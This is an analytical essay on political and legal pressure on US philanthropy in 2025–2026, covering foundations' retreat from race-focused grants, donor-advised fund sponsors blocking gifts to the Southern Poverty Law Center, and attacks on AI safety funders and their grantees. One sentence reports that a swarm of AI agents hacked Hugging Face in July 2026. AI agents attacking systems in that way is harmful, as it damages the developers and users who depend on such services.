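Foundations that stayed could still draw less attention to themselves. The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, which presses foundations to fund social justice, checked 773 foundation websites. It found that nearly 10 per cent had deleted or played down references to race or gender between November 2024 and March 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Retreating From Race* (2026). The timing fits a reaction to Trump's election and his January 2025 order on diversity programmes, but a foundation can edit its website without ending any grants.

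Requests to grantees are better evidence of a change in funding. Candid, which collects data on nonprofits, and ABFE, an association for Black foundation executives, surveyed 246 Black-led nonprofits. More than half said they had felt pressure to tone down their language about race to reassure funders. Omi Bell, who founded Black Girl Ventures to support women entrepreneurs, told the Chronicle that one potential funder had asked whether she would consider taking "Black" out of the name. Her programmes were already open to people of every race, so the name created no obvious legal problem.

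Most of the nonprofit leaders the Chronicle interviewed would not name the funders, because they hoped for future funding from them. This makes their accounts hard to check against lists of grants.

There is weaker evidence that political pressure led the Bezos Earth Fund to stop supporting the Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' plans to cut emissions. Weston's *Jeff Bezos fund ends support for climate group* quotes critics who feared that American billionaires were "bowing down to Trump". The critics were inferring the motive from the timing, and a funder may also end its support because a grant has run its course.

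Nonprofits have become more careful too. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), a research group that advises funders, asked nonprofit leaders in 2025 what they had done to reduce their risks. *A Sector in Crisis* (Buteau, Smith Arrillaga and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent had changed how they described their work in public, 15 per cent had moved their programmes away from certain areas, and 14 per cent had switched some communication from writing to speech.

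### The blocked gifts

Donor-advised funds let donors give without being named on a grant. Flannery and Mittendorf (2025), in *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?*, point out that the public knows relatively little about what these accounts support. But a donor who uses one for privacy also gives the sponsor the power to refuse the grant.

Three sponsors used that power after the Justice Department indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center in April 2026. Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable and DAFgiving360, an affiliate of the brokerage Charles Schwab, stopped their donors from giving to the centre. No court had convicted it and the IRS had not revoked its tax exemption. The three sponsors were among the five American public charities that received the most contributions in 2024, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Shameful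 Hypocrisy of Schwab’s Donor-Advised Fund Affiliate*. About a quarter of individual giving in the United States passes through donor-advised funds, Simani reports.

None of the three fully explained its decision. A spokeswoman for DAFgiving360 said the sponsor may suspend grants to a charity if a governing body that oversees the charity announces an investigation into it. That wording leaves the choice to DAFgiving360, and she would not list the other charities it had suspended. Reporting for ProPublica, Simani examined the treatment of dozens of nonprofits and found that major sponsors continued to fund other institutions under severe legal scrutiny. Charities often had no way to appeal.

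The law did not compel sponsors to stop grants to the centre. The Boston Foundation, a community foundation with its own donor-advised funds, was subject to the same law and kept processing them throughout, despite the indictment. A sponsor could reasonably pause grants in response to new accusations that a charity had defrauded its donors, and it would not be taking sides if it did so for every indicted charity. The uneven treatment and The Boston Foundation's example make this defence much weaker.

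Sponsors drop controversial grants more readily than donors do because they gain so little from any one grant. Under the inequality in the first section, a funder drops a grant when Δp × C, the expected cost of scrutiny, exceeds V, the grant's extra value to the funder. Suppose a donor recommends $10,000 for the centre and thinks this is worth $5,000 more than giving the money to another charity. The sponsor has no such preference, and if it refuses, the donor will probably pick another charity. V is therefore close to zero for the sponsor, and even a tiny risk is enough to block the grant. C is also larger for the sponsor, because trouble over one donor's choice could affect all its other accounts and the brand of the financial company whose name it carries. A former general counsel of Vanguard Charitable told ProPublica that sponsors make these decisions to protect their reputations.

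Critics have also put pressure on sponsors that block charities. On 21 May 2026, sixteen state attorneys general, many of whom regulate charities in their states, wrote to the three sponsors, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Urges Sponsors to Reevaluate Decision to Stop Funding*. They warned that the sponsors were letting the Justice Department's political targeting affect donors' gifts, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *DAFs and Southern Poverty Law Center*. Rush, Marks and Schulkin (2026), in *If Federal Courts Don’t Trust Trump’s DOJ, Should Civil Rights Funders?*, questioned whether sponsors should defer to a department that judges had stopped trusting. More than 40,000 people signed a petition to Fidelity, according to Color Of Change's *Fidelity is Helping Trump Blacklist Civil Rights Groups*. Fidelity's block was still in place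 when the campaigners prepared to deliver the petition to its board in October.

### Open letters and extra money

Foundations began organising a joint defence in spring 2025, after the administration had targeted law firms and universities one at a time. The presidents of the McKnight, MacArthur and Freedom Together foundations launched a campaign called Unite in Advance. Its April statement defended charities' freedom to give and eventually gathered 723 signatures, according to ImpactAlpha's *Foundation leaders ‘unite in advance’ of expected attacks on spending and speaking*.

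A second letter, on 17 September, was riskier to sign because it came a week after Charlie Kirk's murder and two days after Vice President Vance singled out Ford and Open Society. More than 100 foundations signed at first, including Ford, MacArthur, Knight and Robert Wood Johnson. They condemned political violence and rejected attempts to use it to "mischaracterize our good work or restrict our fundamental freedoms", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *100-Plus Foundations Stand United as White House Goes on the Attack* (2025). The number of signers later passed 180, according to the Chronicle's *Philanthropy Leaders Decry Trump's Order to Investigate Liberal Groups*.

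Even this letter was cautious, since the signers did not directly mention the Trump administration. It also had far fewer signers than the April statement. Fear may be one reason, but another may be that the April statement was more general and attracted some conservative-leaning funders. Michael Hartmann of the Capital Research Center praised the September signers for condemning violence but thought they were too defensive. He suggested "at least some introspection" about the results of their grants.

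Some foundations also raised their spending:

| Foundation | Announced in 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| MacArthur | February | From 5% to 6% of assets for two years, about $150 million |
| Freedom Together | February | Payout doubled to 10% of assets |
| Hewlett | March or April | An extra $50 million in 2025 |
| Skoll | March or April | 30% more in grants in 2025 |

Most of the extra money was a response to federal budget cuts, so it is weak evidence that these foundations were defying investigators. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, called the freezes on foreign aid and federal grants "a major crisis for our sector" (Fortune, *The MacArthur Foundation will increase giving by $150 million*, 2025). A foundation can double its spending without funding anything controversial, for example by giving all of it to food banks. Freedom Together took more of a political risk, because it also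 began giving more grants to gay and transgender rights groups.

By April 2025, 79 funders, ten of them anonymous, had signed "Meet the Moment", a pledge to increase their grants, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *70-Plus Foundations ‘Meet the Moment’ and Pledge to Increase Their Grants* (2025). More than 800 had signed a similar pledge early in the Covid pandemic. Shaady Salehi, one of the organisers, suspected that fear of retaliation had kept funders away. Kathleen Enright, president of the Council on Foundations, said the response was weaker because foundations had expected the government to be their partner in 2020 and no longer knew what to expect from it.

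Enright also thought it was sometimes best to stay quiet in public while Congress debated taxes, so that Republicans would not see foundations as part of the left. The Council on Foundations' *Year In Review 2025* (2026) credits the council's lobbying with helping to defeat the proposed tax increase on foundations. Staying quiet may therefore have been good tactics for a lobbying group, regardless of its effect on grantees' morale.

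Foundations also prepared for legal trouble. Some shared lawyers' names, pooled money for legal support and paid for physical security, but they were wary of revealing their plans, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facing Free Speech Threats, Foundations Prepare for Next Volley* (2025). About 40 of the 227 foundations in CEP's 2025 survey had started helping grantees with legal support.

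A few funders openly refused to change course. Devex reported in October 2025 that Open Society planned to keep its American programmes and go to court if necessary. Three months earlier, the Packard Foundation had created a racial justice programme. Rey Ramsey, president of the Nathan Cummings Foundation, told the Chronicle, "Our beliefs are not seasonally adjustable." He had asked lawyers whether the foundation's racial justice grants were legal, and he kept the strategy after they confirmed that the grants were, since the foundation did not choose grantees strictly by race.

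### A lawyer's advice

Ramsey also warned that assessments of legal risk can "run amok" and drive leaders away from their values. Joshua Mintz, the MacArthur Foundation's general counsel, has tried to describe an assessment that would avoid this. He gives his personal views in *Inside Job* (Mintz, 2026), a paper for a Georgetown conference on tax-exempt organisations.

He thinks the board, working closely with the chief executive, should decide how much risk to accept. Lawyers should first brief them in confidence on the dangers, and staff should then hear clearly what the board decided. Trustees would have to judge for themselves whether the work is worth the risk, so they could not hide behind legal advice as easily as they could after 1969. Programme officers would also have less reason to guess what the board would tolerate and discourage applicants on their own.

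Mintz suggests that the board consider how important a grant is to the foundation's mission, how likely the foundation is to become a target, and whether it could survive an investigation and a lawsuit. These factors roughly correspond to V, Δp and C in the inequality. A foundation devoted to racial justice should accept more risk for a racial justice grant than a foundation with a different mission.

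Mintz's best-known principle is "Follow the law but don’t be anticipatorily obedient." He means that a foundation should obey the law as it stands, without guessing how it will change or adopting the administration's reading of it. He admits that compliance and anticipatory obedience can be hard to tell apart, especially in discrimination law. The Gates Foundation, for example, changed the terms of a scholarship programme that a conservative group said excluded people by race. The group still asked the IRS to investigate, and Mintz thinks the request failed partly because of the earlier change. The foundation may have retreated under pressure, but it may also have corrected a real legal weakness.

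Much of the paper is practical advice. Mintz wants foundations to file accurate tax returns, check grantees carefully and help them pay for lawyers, financial controls and cybersecurity. Mintz also advises foundations to have a policy for keeping and deleting documents, to stop deleting anything relevant as soon as an inquiry begins, and to avoid needlessly provocative language in documents that investigators might obtain.

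Some of this advice could produce the timidity he wants to avoid. He suggests that a foundation consider making only "high conviction" grants, because even a few grants outside its main work could bring unwarranted risk. A nervous board is already likely to drop those outside grants first. He also recommends extra checks on groups involved in protests, immigration or transgender rights. These checks may protect the groups, but they also make the groups more expensive to fund, as the 1969 rules did for new organisations with few donors. A foundation is less likely to have this effect if it pays for its grantees' lawyers than if it only sends them a longer questionnaire.

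### What the surveys measured

Surveys cover many more funders than the named cases do, but they were not designed to isolate the effect of investigations.

| Survey | Date | Replies | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foundations: grantmaking members | March 2025 | 183 of 757 | 27% planned to give more |
| CEP: foundations giving at least $5 million a year | August and September 2025 | 227 of 763 | Almost a third had raised their payout; nearly two-thirds had made emergency grants |
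| CEP: nonprofits with foundation funding | August and September 2025 | 408 of 893 | Nearly 70% had lost money from at least one source |
| CEP: nonprofits with foundation funding | February 2026 | 380 of 887 | 44% had lost some foundation money; 57% found foundation grants harder to get |

Among foundations that raised their payout, the median increase was 2 per cent of the endowment. For a foundation with a $1 billion endowment, that would add $20 million to the usual $50 million in grants.

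The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP) asked people about the effects of the "current context", which it defined as "the series of events led by the U.S. federal government", including new laws, executive orders and budget decisions. A foundation would therefore count as responding whether it made an emergency grant because a clinic had lost federal money or dropped a grant because it feared an audit. After an earlier survey, CEP acknowledged in its *Political Climate and Equity Snapshot Methodology* (2025) that such data cannot prove causes and that the leaders who reply may have thought more about politics than those who do not.

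Foundation leaders did not seem very frightened in the 2025 survey. Only 9 per cent saw a significant risk to their foundation's freedom to operate, although 46 per cent were concerned about legal risks and 14 per cent about government action that could force them to close. However, the survey ended on 24 September, the day before Trump signed NSPM-7. A month later, *Inside the Trump-Induced 'Chilling Effect' on Liberal Philanthropy* (Kaminsky, 2025) quoted the head of a nonprofit that oversees more than $1 billion as saying that "everybody is concerned across the board about being investigated". In June 2026, nonprofit advocates were still warning of a chilling effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax-Exempts Worry Fresh Scrutiny Will Make Donors Flee* (2026). These expressions of fear do not show how many grants stopped.

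Many foundations gave more, yet 44 per cent of nonprofits had lost foundation funding. *State of Nonprofits 2026* (Grundhoefer, Smith Arrillaga and Buteau, 2026) reports the 44 per cent but gives no comparable figure for an ordinary year, when some grants would also end. Foundations may have moved money from existing grantees to emergencies. Almost 90 per cent of foundation leaders also reported more demand for their money in 2025. An Urban Institute survey from April to June 2025 found that about a third of nonprofits had lost government funding. About a fifth of those hit by cuts were already serving fewer people, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Third of U.S. Nonprofits That Serve Communities Lost Government Funding*. Many of the nonprofits that lost government funding would have turned to foundations.

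Foundations also normally make some adjustments when a new administration arrives. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Majority of Foundations Say Trump Policies Are Prompting Grant-Making Changes* (2017) reported that nearly three-quarters of 162 foundation leaders told CEP they had changed or would change something because of Trump. In the Council on Foundations' 2025 survey, about 80 per cent expected to respond in some way. The surveys asked different questions, but the similar totals are a reason not to attribute every change in 2025 to scrutiny.

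In CEP's 2025 survey, 69 per cent of foundation leaders rated their own foundation moderately or very effective in its willingness to take risks, but only 30 per cent of nonprofit leaders rated their funders that highly. One foundation leader told the researchers that established foundations were moving "more and more towards so-called noncontroversial areas of work", much as Whitney Young had predicted in 1969.

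### Which causes lost most

Foundations have both retreated and resisted, and the best evidence of retreat concerns work explicitly about race. Aaron Dorfman, who runs the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, told the Chronicle he had "no question" that some foundations had pulled back from such work. One nonprofit leader told CEP that funders' programmes for Black-led organisations were "just gone". In Atlanta, Janelle Williams of Kindred Futures, which aims to reduce the racial wealth gap, said some groups it works with had cut up to half their staff after losing foundation and government money.

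CEP's surveys do not confirm that foundations cut funding for these causes more than for others. In 2025, Buteau and colleagues found no meaningful differences between fields in nonprofits' overall funding cuts, except that groups working on immigration or the environment had federal funding cut slightly more often. Foundations that funded social justice were slightly more likely than others to make emergency grants and to increase unrestricted grants. In February 2026, leaders of social justice groups reported more difficulty than other leaders in raising money from individuals and the government, but Grundhoefer and colleagues do not report the same difference for foundation grants.

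The social justice category may hide losses among groups that put race in their names or mission statements. A foundation could keep its social justice budget unchanged but move money from a Black-led group to one that talks about poverty, and a survey of giving by field would show no change. Foundations' tax returns for 2025 and 2026 name each grantee, so researchers will eventually be able to look for such shifts.

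## Political attacks on the funders of AI safety work, 2023 to 2026

None of the best-known foundations that received congressional letters in 2025 and 2026 mainly funded AI safety, which is research and policy work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. The largest AI safety funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also funds global health and farm animal welfare, has given away about $7 billion, and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026 (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Its founders and many of its early staff sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good per dollar or hour.

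### Policy staff in Washington

Open Philanthropy's AI grants drew political attention in October 2023, when *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) described how the foundation was paying for policy staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before, paid more than a dozen fellows to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence for work on advanced AI, and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

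A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and other groups fund fellows in Congress too. Open Philanthropy also supported several of the institutions that advised Congress on AI:

| Recipient | Grants | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million, then $42 million | Before its 2019 launch, then 2021 |
| RAND, a research institute | $5.5 million for AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity | 2023 |
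| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | 2022 |
| First group of Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |

Several of the critics Bordelon interviewed were academics who wanted more regulation of AI but thought Open Philanthropy was directing Congress's attention to the wrong dangers. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would crowd out bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction". He also thought Congress would focus on AI only once, so a distraction could be damaging. A RAND spokesman replied that analysts could study both kinds of harm.

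The "science fiction" criticism looks weaker after July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for AI developers. OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy had helped to start and had funded with $36 million in November 2025, Smith reports. The breach shows why somebody needed to study AI systems that act on their own, though it does not show that AI will destroy humanity.

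### Senator Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

On 21 November 2024 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas who wanted less regulation of AI, wrote to ask the attorney general, Merrick Garland, about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit research group. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz said the centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That week the centre was hosting an invitation-only conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. It had also commented on proposed federal AI policies and spoken at a Senate forum, and its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington.

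Cruz asked for three sets of documents by 12 December: any registration by the centre, its correspondence with the Justice Department about FARA since January 2023, and its communications under the department's AI initiative. He was then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee but not its chairman, and Garland left office two months later.

Cruz's legal argument had a gap, because a group does not have to register just for being foreign. He showed that the centre had British leaders and research collaborations with the British institute, but not that anyone was directing its work. He also called the centre a "principal of a foreign agent", which would put the duty to register on somebody else. He might have done better to argue that the centre's small American subsidiary was acting for its British parent. He anticipated a defence based on the exemption for academic work, arguing that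 a group loses the exemption by engaging in politics.

Cruz portrayed AI safety as a route to censorship and "left-wing social policy", and his examples were misinformation, bias and inequality. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had accused Open Philanthropy of diverting attention from such problems. Cruz treated people worried about misinformation and people worried about losing control of AI as one camp, although the two groups had been competing for Congress's attention. He did not name Open Philanthropy or any other AI safety funder.

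### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

A year later David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked the funders directly. He wrote on X that Americans distrusted AI because of a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology industry culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype), Vitalik Buterin (the creator of Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. She estimated that these donors had spent more than $1 billion studying or reducing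 the risk that AI poses to human survival, and that Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest donor. She concluded that the movement was "top down", not grassroots.

Weiss-Blatt's account of the money's sources is easier to accept than Sacks's claims about its effects. Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to measure the effect of donations. Some of the $1 billion also paid for technical research, so the total was not an advertising budget.

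Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers the billionaires discussed. He added that a risk is no less real because rich people believe in it. This was a good answer in 2025, but his claim about what most people worry about now looks weaker. By September 2026, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, according to a Politico poll cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Donors may have contributed to this concern, but by then the heads of leading AI companies were giving similar warnings.

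Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks that AI had "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. It called the work it supported "thoughtful" and "nonpartisan".

That month the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* raised a narrower complaint about journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of reporters at Bloomberg, the Guardian, NBC News and other outlets. It had 16 fellows in 2025, up from seven the year before. The newspaper found that the fellows often wrote about AI safety and regulation, but also about deepfakes, cheating and energy use, which are not special concerns of effective altruists. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that neither the centre nor its donors controlled what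 fellows wrote.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 OpenAI began demanding that some AI safety groups name their donors. Elon Musk had sued to stop the company's conversion to a for-profit structure, and OpenAI's lawyers used the case to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised the plan. OpenAI, not a government official, chose the targets, so a group that became more cautious as a result would be responding to private pressure.

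*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) lists seven subpoena recipients: The Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation. Most campaign or do legal work, but the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute also make grants.

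OpenAI asked whether Musk had funded the groups, but many of the subpoenas sought much more. The company wanted The Midas Project to identify every donor, with dates and amounts, and to hand over everything it had about OpenAI's governance and restructuring. It also asked Encode for all communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had helped pass. It asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills.

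Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief in the case opposing the restructuring. The other groups had also seemed to oppose it and could in theory have had Musk's backing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. That is a fair reason to ask about Musk's money, but a poor one to ask for the names of all other donors or for a group's correspondence about a state law.

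Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, believed that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and said that Musk was not involved with Encode. In *OpenAI #15*, Zvi quotes Calvin's account of a sheriff's deputy bringing the subpoena to his door at dinner time. Joshua Achiam, a team leader at OpenAI, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

The subpoenas were a heavy burden for such small organisations. The Midas Project had one employee, Tyler Johnston, and had raised less than $75,000 the year before. Every insurer he approached about legal cover turned him down, at least one because of the dispute. Encode, with three staff, found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that the subpoenas drew attention away from OpenAI's restructuring.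 She argued that OpenAI had built up its assets for the "explicit, charitable purpose of benefiting humanity" (NBC News, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025).

Recipients of these subpoenas were better protected than they would have been against Congress, because a judge could narrow or quash a demand. Lawyers told Johnston that he did not have to produce everything. In August the court had already said that it was reconsidering part of OpenAI's evidence-gathering after seeing how much the company wanted. But going to court also costs money, and Johnston's case had shown that a critic might have very little of it.

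### Letters about foreign influence

In February 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee held a hearing on foreign money in American nonprofits, which it summarised in *Six Key Moments* (2026). That summer other Republicans raised the same concern about AI.

| Date in 2026 | Senders | Recipients | Whom they accused | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Brett Guthrie, John Joyce and Bob Latta, House Energy and Commerce | The FBI director and the heads of Trump's science and technology council | China and "billionaire-backed activism" | A briefing by 18 June |
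| 10 June | Senator Tom Cotton | The acting attorney general | The Chinese Communist Party and Neville Roy Singham's network | A full investigation |
| 21 July | Lance Gooden and five other House Republicans | The acting attorney general | Singham's network and the Party for Socialism and Liberation | A review of foreign funding and FARA registration |

The first letter concerned opposition to the data centres that AI companies need. Guthrie, the committee's chair, alleged "strong evidence" of Chinese-linked influence (Portuondo, 2026, *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*). The letter cited a report by Power The Future, an energy advocacy group, on environmental organisations and their wealthy donors (Grant County Beat, *PTF report spurs congressional calls for FBI investigation into foreign donors*). Trump rejected the theory the same day (Washington Examiner,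 2026, *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US*).

Senator Tom Cotton's letter to the Justice Department came closest to AI safety. *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), published by his office, reproduces his complaint about a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on "the existential threat of AI". Cotton called two of the four speakers Chinese government affiliates, including a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Inviting a Chinese professor to discuss AI risk does not make anyone a foreign agent, and international work on AI safety would be difficult without such invitations. Cotton also wrote that foreign-funded charities had reportedly sent more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, a significant part of it to campaigners against data centres, though he accepted that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs.

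Representative Gooden and his colleagues relied mainly on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute. In a 2026 letter from Gooden's office, they asked whether "any organizations" advocating on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA. That wording would cover an American group arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, a policy the Chinese government opposes. They also cited a Fox News report that the Justice Department had begun a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups.

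Neither Cotton nor Gooden named Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving or any other main AI safety funder. In September the House Science Committee also wrote about foreign influence on AI debates, followed by the Ways and Means Committee jointly with the House's China committee. Concern about AI does not make an AI safety funder a target of such letters unless they name it or request its records.

### September 2026

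Senior officials began attacking effective altruism by name in mid-September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower AI development. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a rival AI company, and some of them had close ties to effective altruism. On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

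The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Sacks, a former AI czar who still advised Trump, repeated his charge about a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

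Trump and his officials had policy reasons to object. They believed that regulation would help China win the AI race and, according to Forlini, feared that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. The movement was also an easy political target. In a 2024 survey, 70 per cent of its members were left-leaning, and they were mostly young, white, male and highly educated.

These remarks were mostly about an ideology and Anthropic. The company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk. None of the quoted officials threatened a funder's tax exemption or announced an investigation of its grants.

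News outlets wrote more about the funding. On 15 September, Mizell (2026) reported critics' claims that groups linked to Dustin Moskovitz were running a coordinated campaign (*Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*). Two days later, Crozier (2026) questioned the independence of organisations that warned about AI (*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). In October, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown (*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*). A shared donor can explain why several groups exist and what they work on, but to show that the groups coordinated, a critic would need evidence that they agreed on a plan or followed instructions.

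The largest figures come from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. It describes effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic as a political and philanthropic machine that has spent $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. The donors have therefore not yet given about 86 per cent of the total. The $5.9 billion also seems a poor measure of spending on AI policy, because $3.9 billion of it came from Coefficient Giving, which supports many other causes. But the group also counts $135 million in political donations from Moskovitz, all to Democrats, which makes it harder for Republicans to believe that the AI work he funds is nonpartisan.

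Working with conservatives has not removed the suspicion. More than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a group called Humans First asking Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful new AI models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists had played a part in the group's origins and that some Trump allies wondered whether it was a front for wealthy donors. If Republicans dismiss a campaign because of who helped start it, funders will have trouble showing that support for AI rules crosses party lines.

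Trump himself sounded milder in November. He was more willing to admit that AI carried risks, but he did not accept the laws that many AI safety groups wanted. Reuters reported early that month that he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

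As of early December 2026, no official inquiry into Coefficient Giving or any other main AI safety funder was publicly known, though there may have been a confidential one.

### Too close to the AI companies

Other critics think that AI safety funders are too friendly to the industry. Torres (2026), a former effective altruist who now calls the movement a "dangerous cult", warned in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that Anthropic's share sale would bring the movement billions of dollars. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement was also too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should lead the opposition instead. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, published in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect, Hauser (2026) suggested that people who really believed in catastrophic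 risk would compromise on their other political preferences to prevent it.

These critics can point to close personal and financial ties. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on its board in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the movement's own online forum, criticized the company's leaders for playing down these connections.

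Moskovitz seems uneasy about the company too. The New York Times reported that he had repeatedly said he worried that AI, and Anthropic itself, were advancing too quickly for society to control. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $80 billion, and his stake was expected to be worth billions. In the Times article, which Matrice Jacobine (2026) quotes in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, he said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety". His investment makes it hard to believe Sacks's picture of a donor simply trying to stop AI, but this does not settle whether the investment affects which policies his grantees support.

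### Influence, disclosure and conflicts of interest

The critics' best argument, which requires no conspiracy, is that a few donors pay for much of the work in a small field. Georgetown's centre got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. The centre said that it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research, and some of its staff did stress present-day harms. But a funder can shape a field without dictating any conclusions, as René Wormser argued about social science in the 1950s. His argument is at least as plausible for AI safety, which had fewer large funders.

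Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Bordelon that it also supported people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith in an interview that philanthropy should fund work that has a strong ethical case but no majority of voters or market behind it. He said governments move too slowly to build expertise on AI, and "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. This is a good reason to pay for research, but it is less persuasive as a defence of paying staff who help to write laws, because laws are supposed to need a majority.

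The AI industry has concentrated money of its own. CNBC reported that Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, was connected to a group that had launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy (quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*). Without philanthropic money, Congress would hear even more from companies with products to sell. Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot made a similar point in 2023, saying that government offices needed their own experts so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower them.

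Critics have a stronger case on disclosure. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy. "There should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", he said. Zwetsloot answered that Horizon was independent and did not direct fellows to particular offices or choose them for their views on AI risk. However, Open Philanthropy had written in 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing "ideological diversity". Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not give a total for its spending on the fellows.

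Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, gave critics another reason for suspicion in April 2023, when he sent several people a detailed plan for licensing AI and asked them to keep it "off the public internet". He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said he wanted privacy because the draft was unfinished, and that no funder could influence its findings. People in Washington ordinarily circulate drafts this way, but the public can't judge a proposal that legislators' staff have already seen. NBC News handled a similar problem better in 2025. When its Tarbell fellow wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against critics, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC told readers that the institute helped to fund Tarbell, which paid the reporter.

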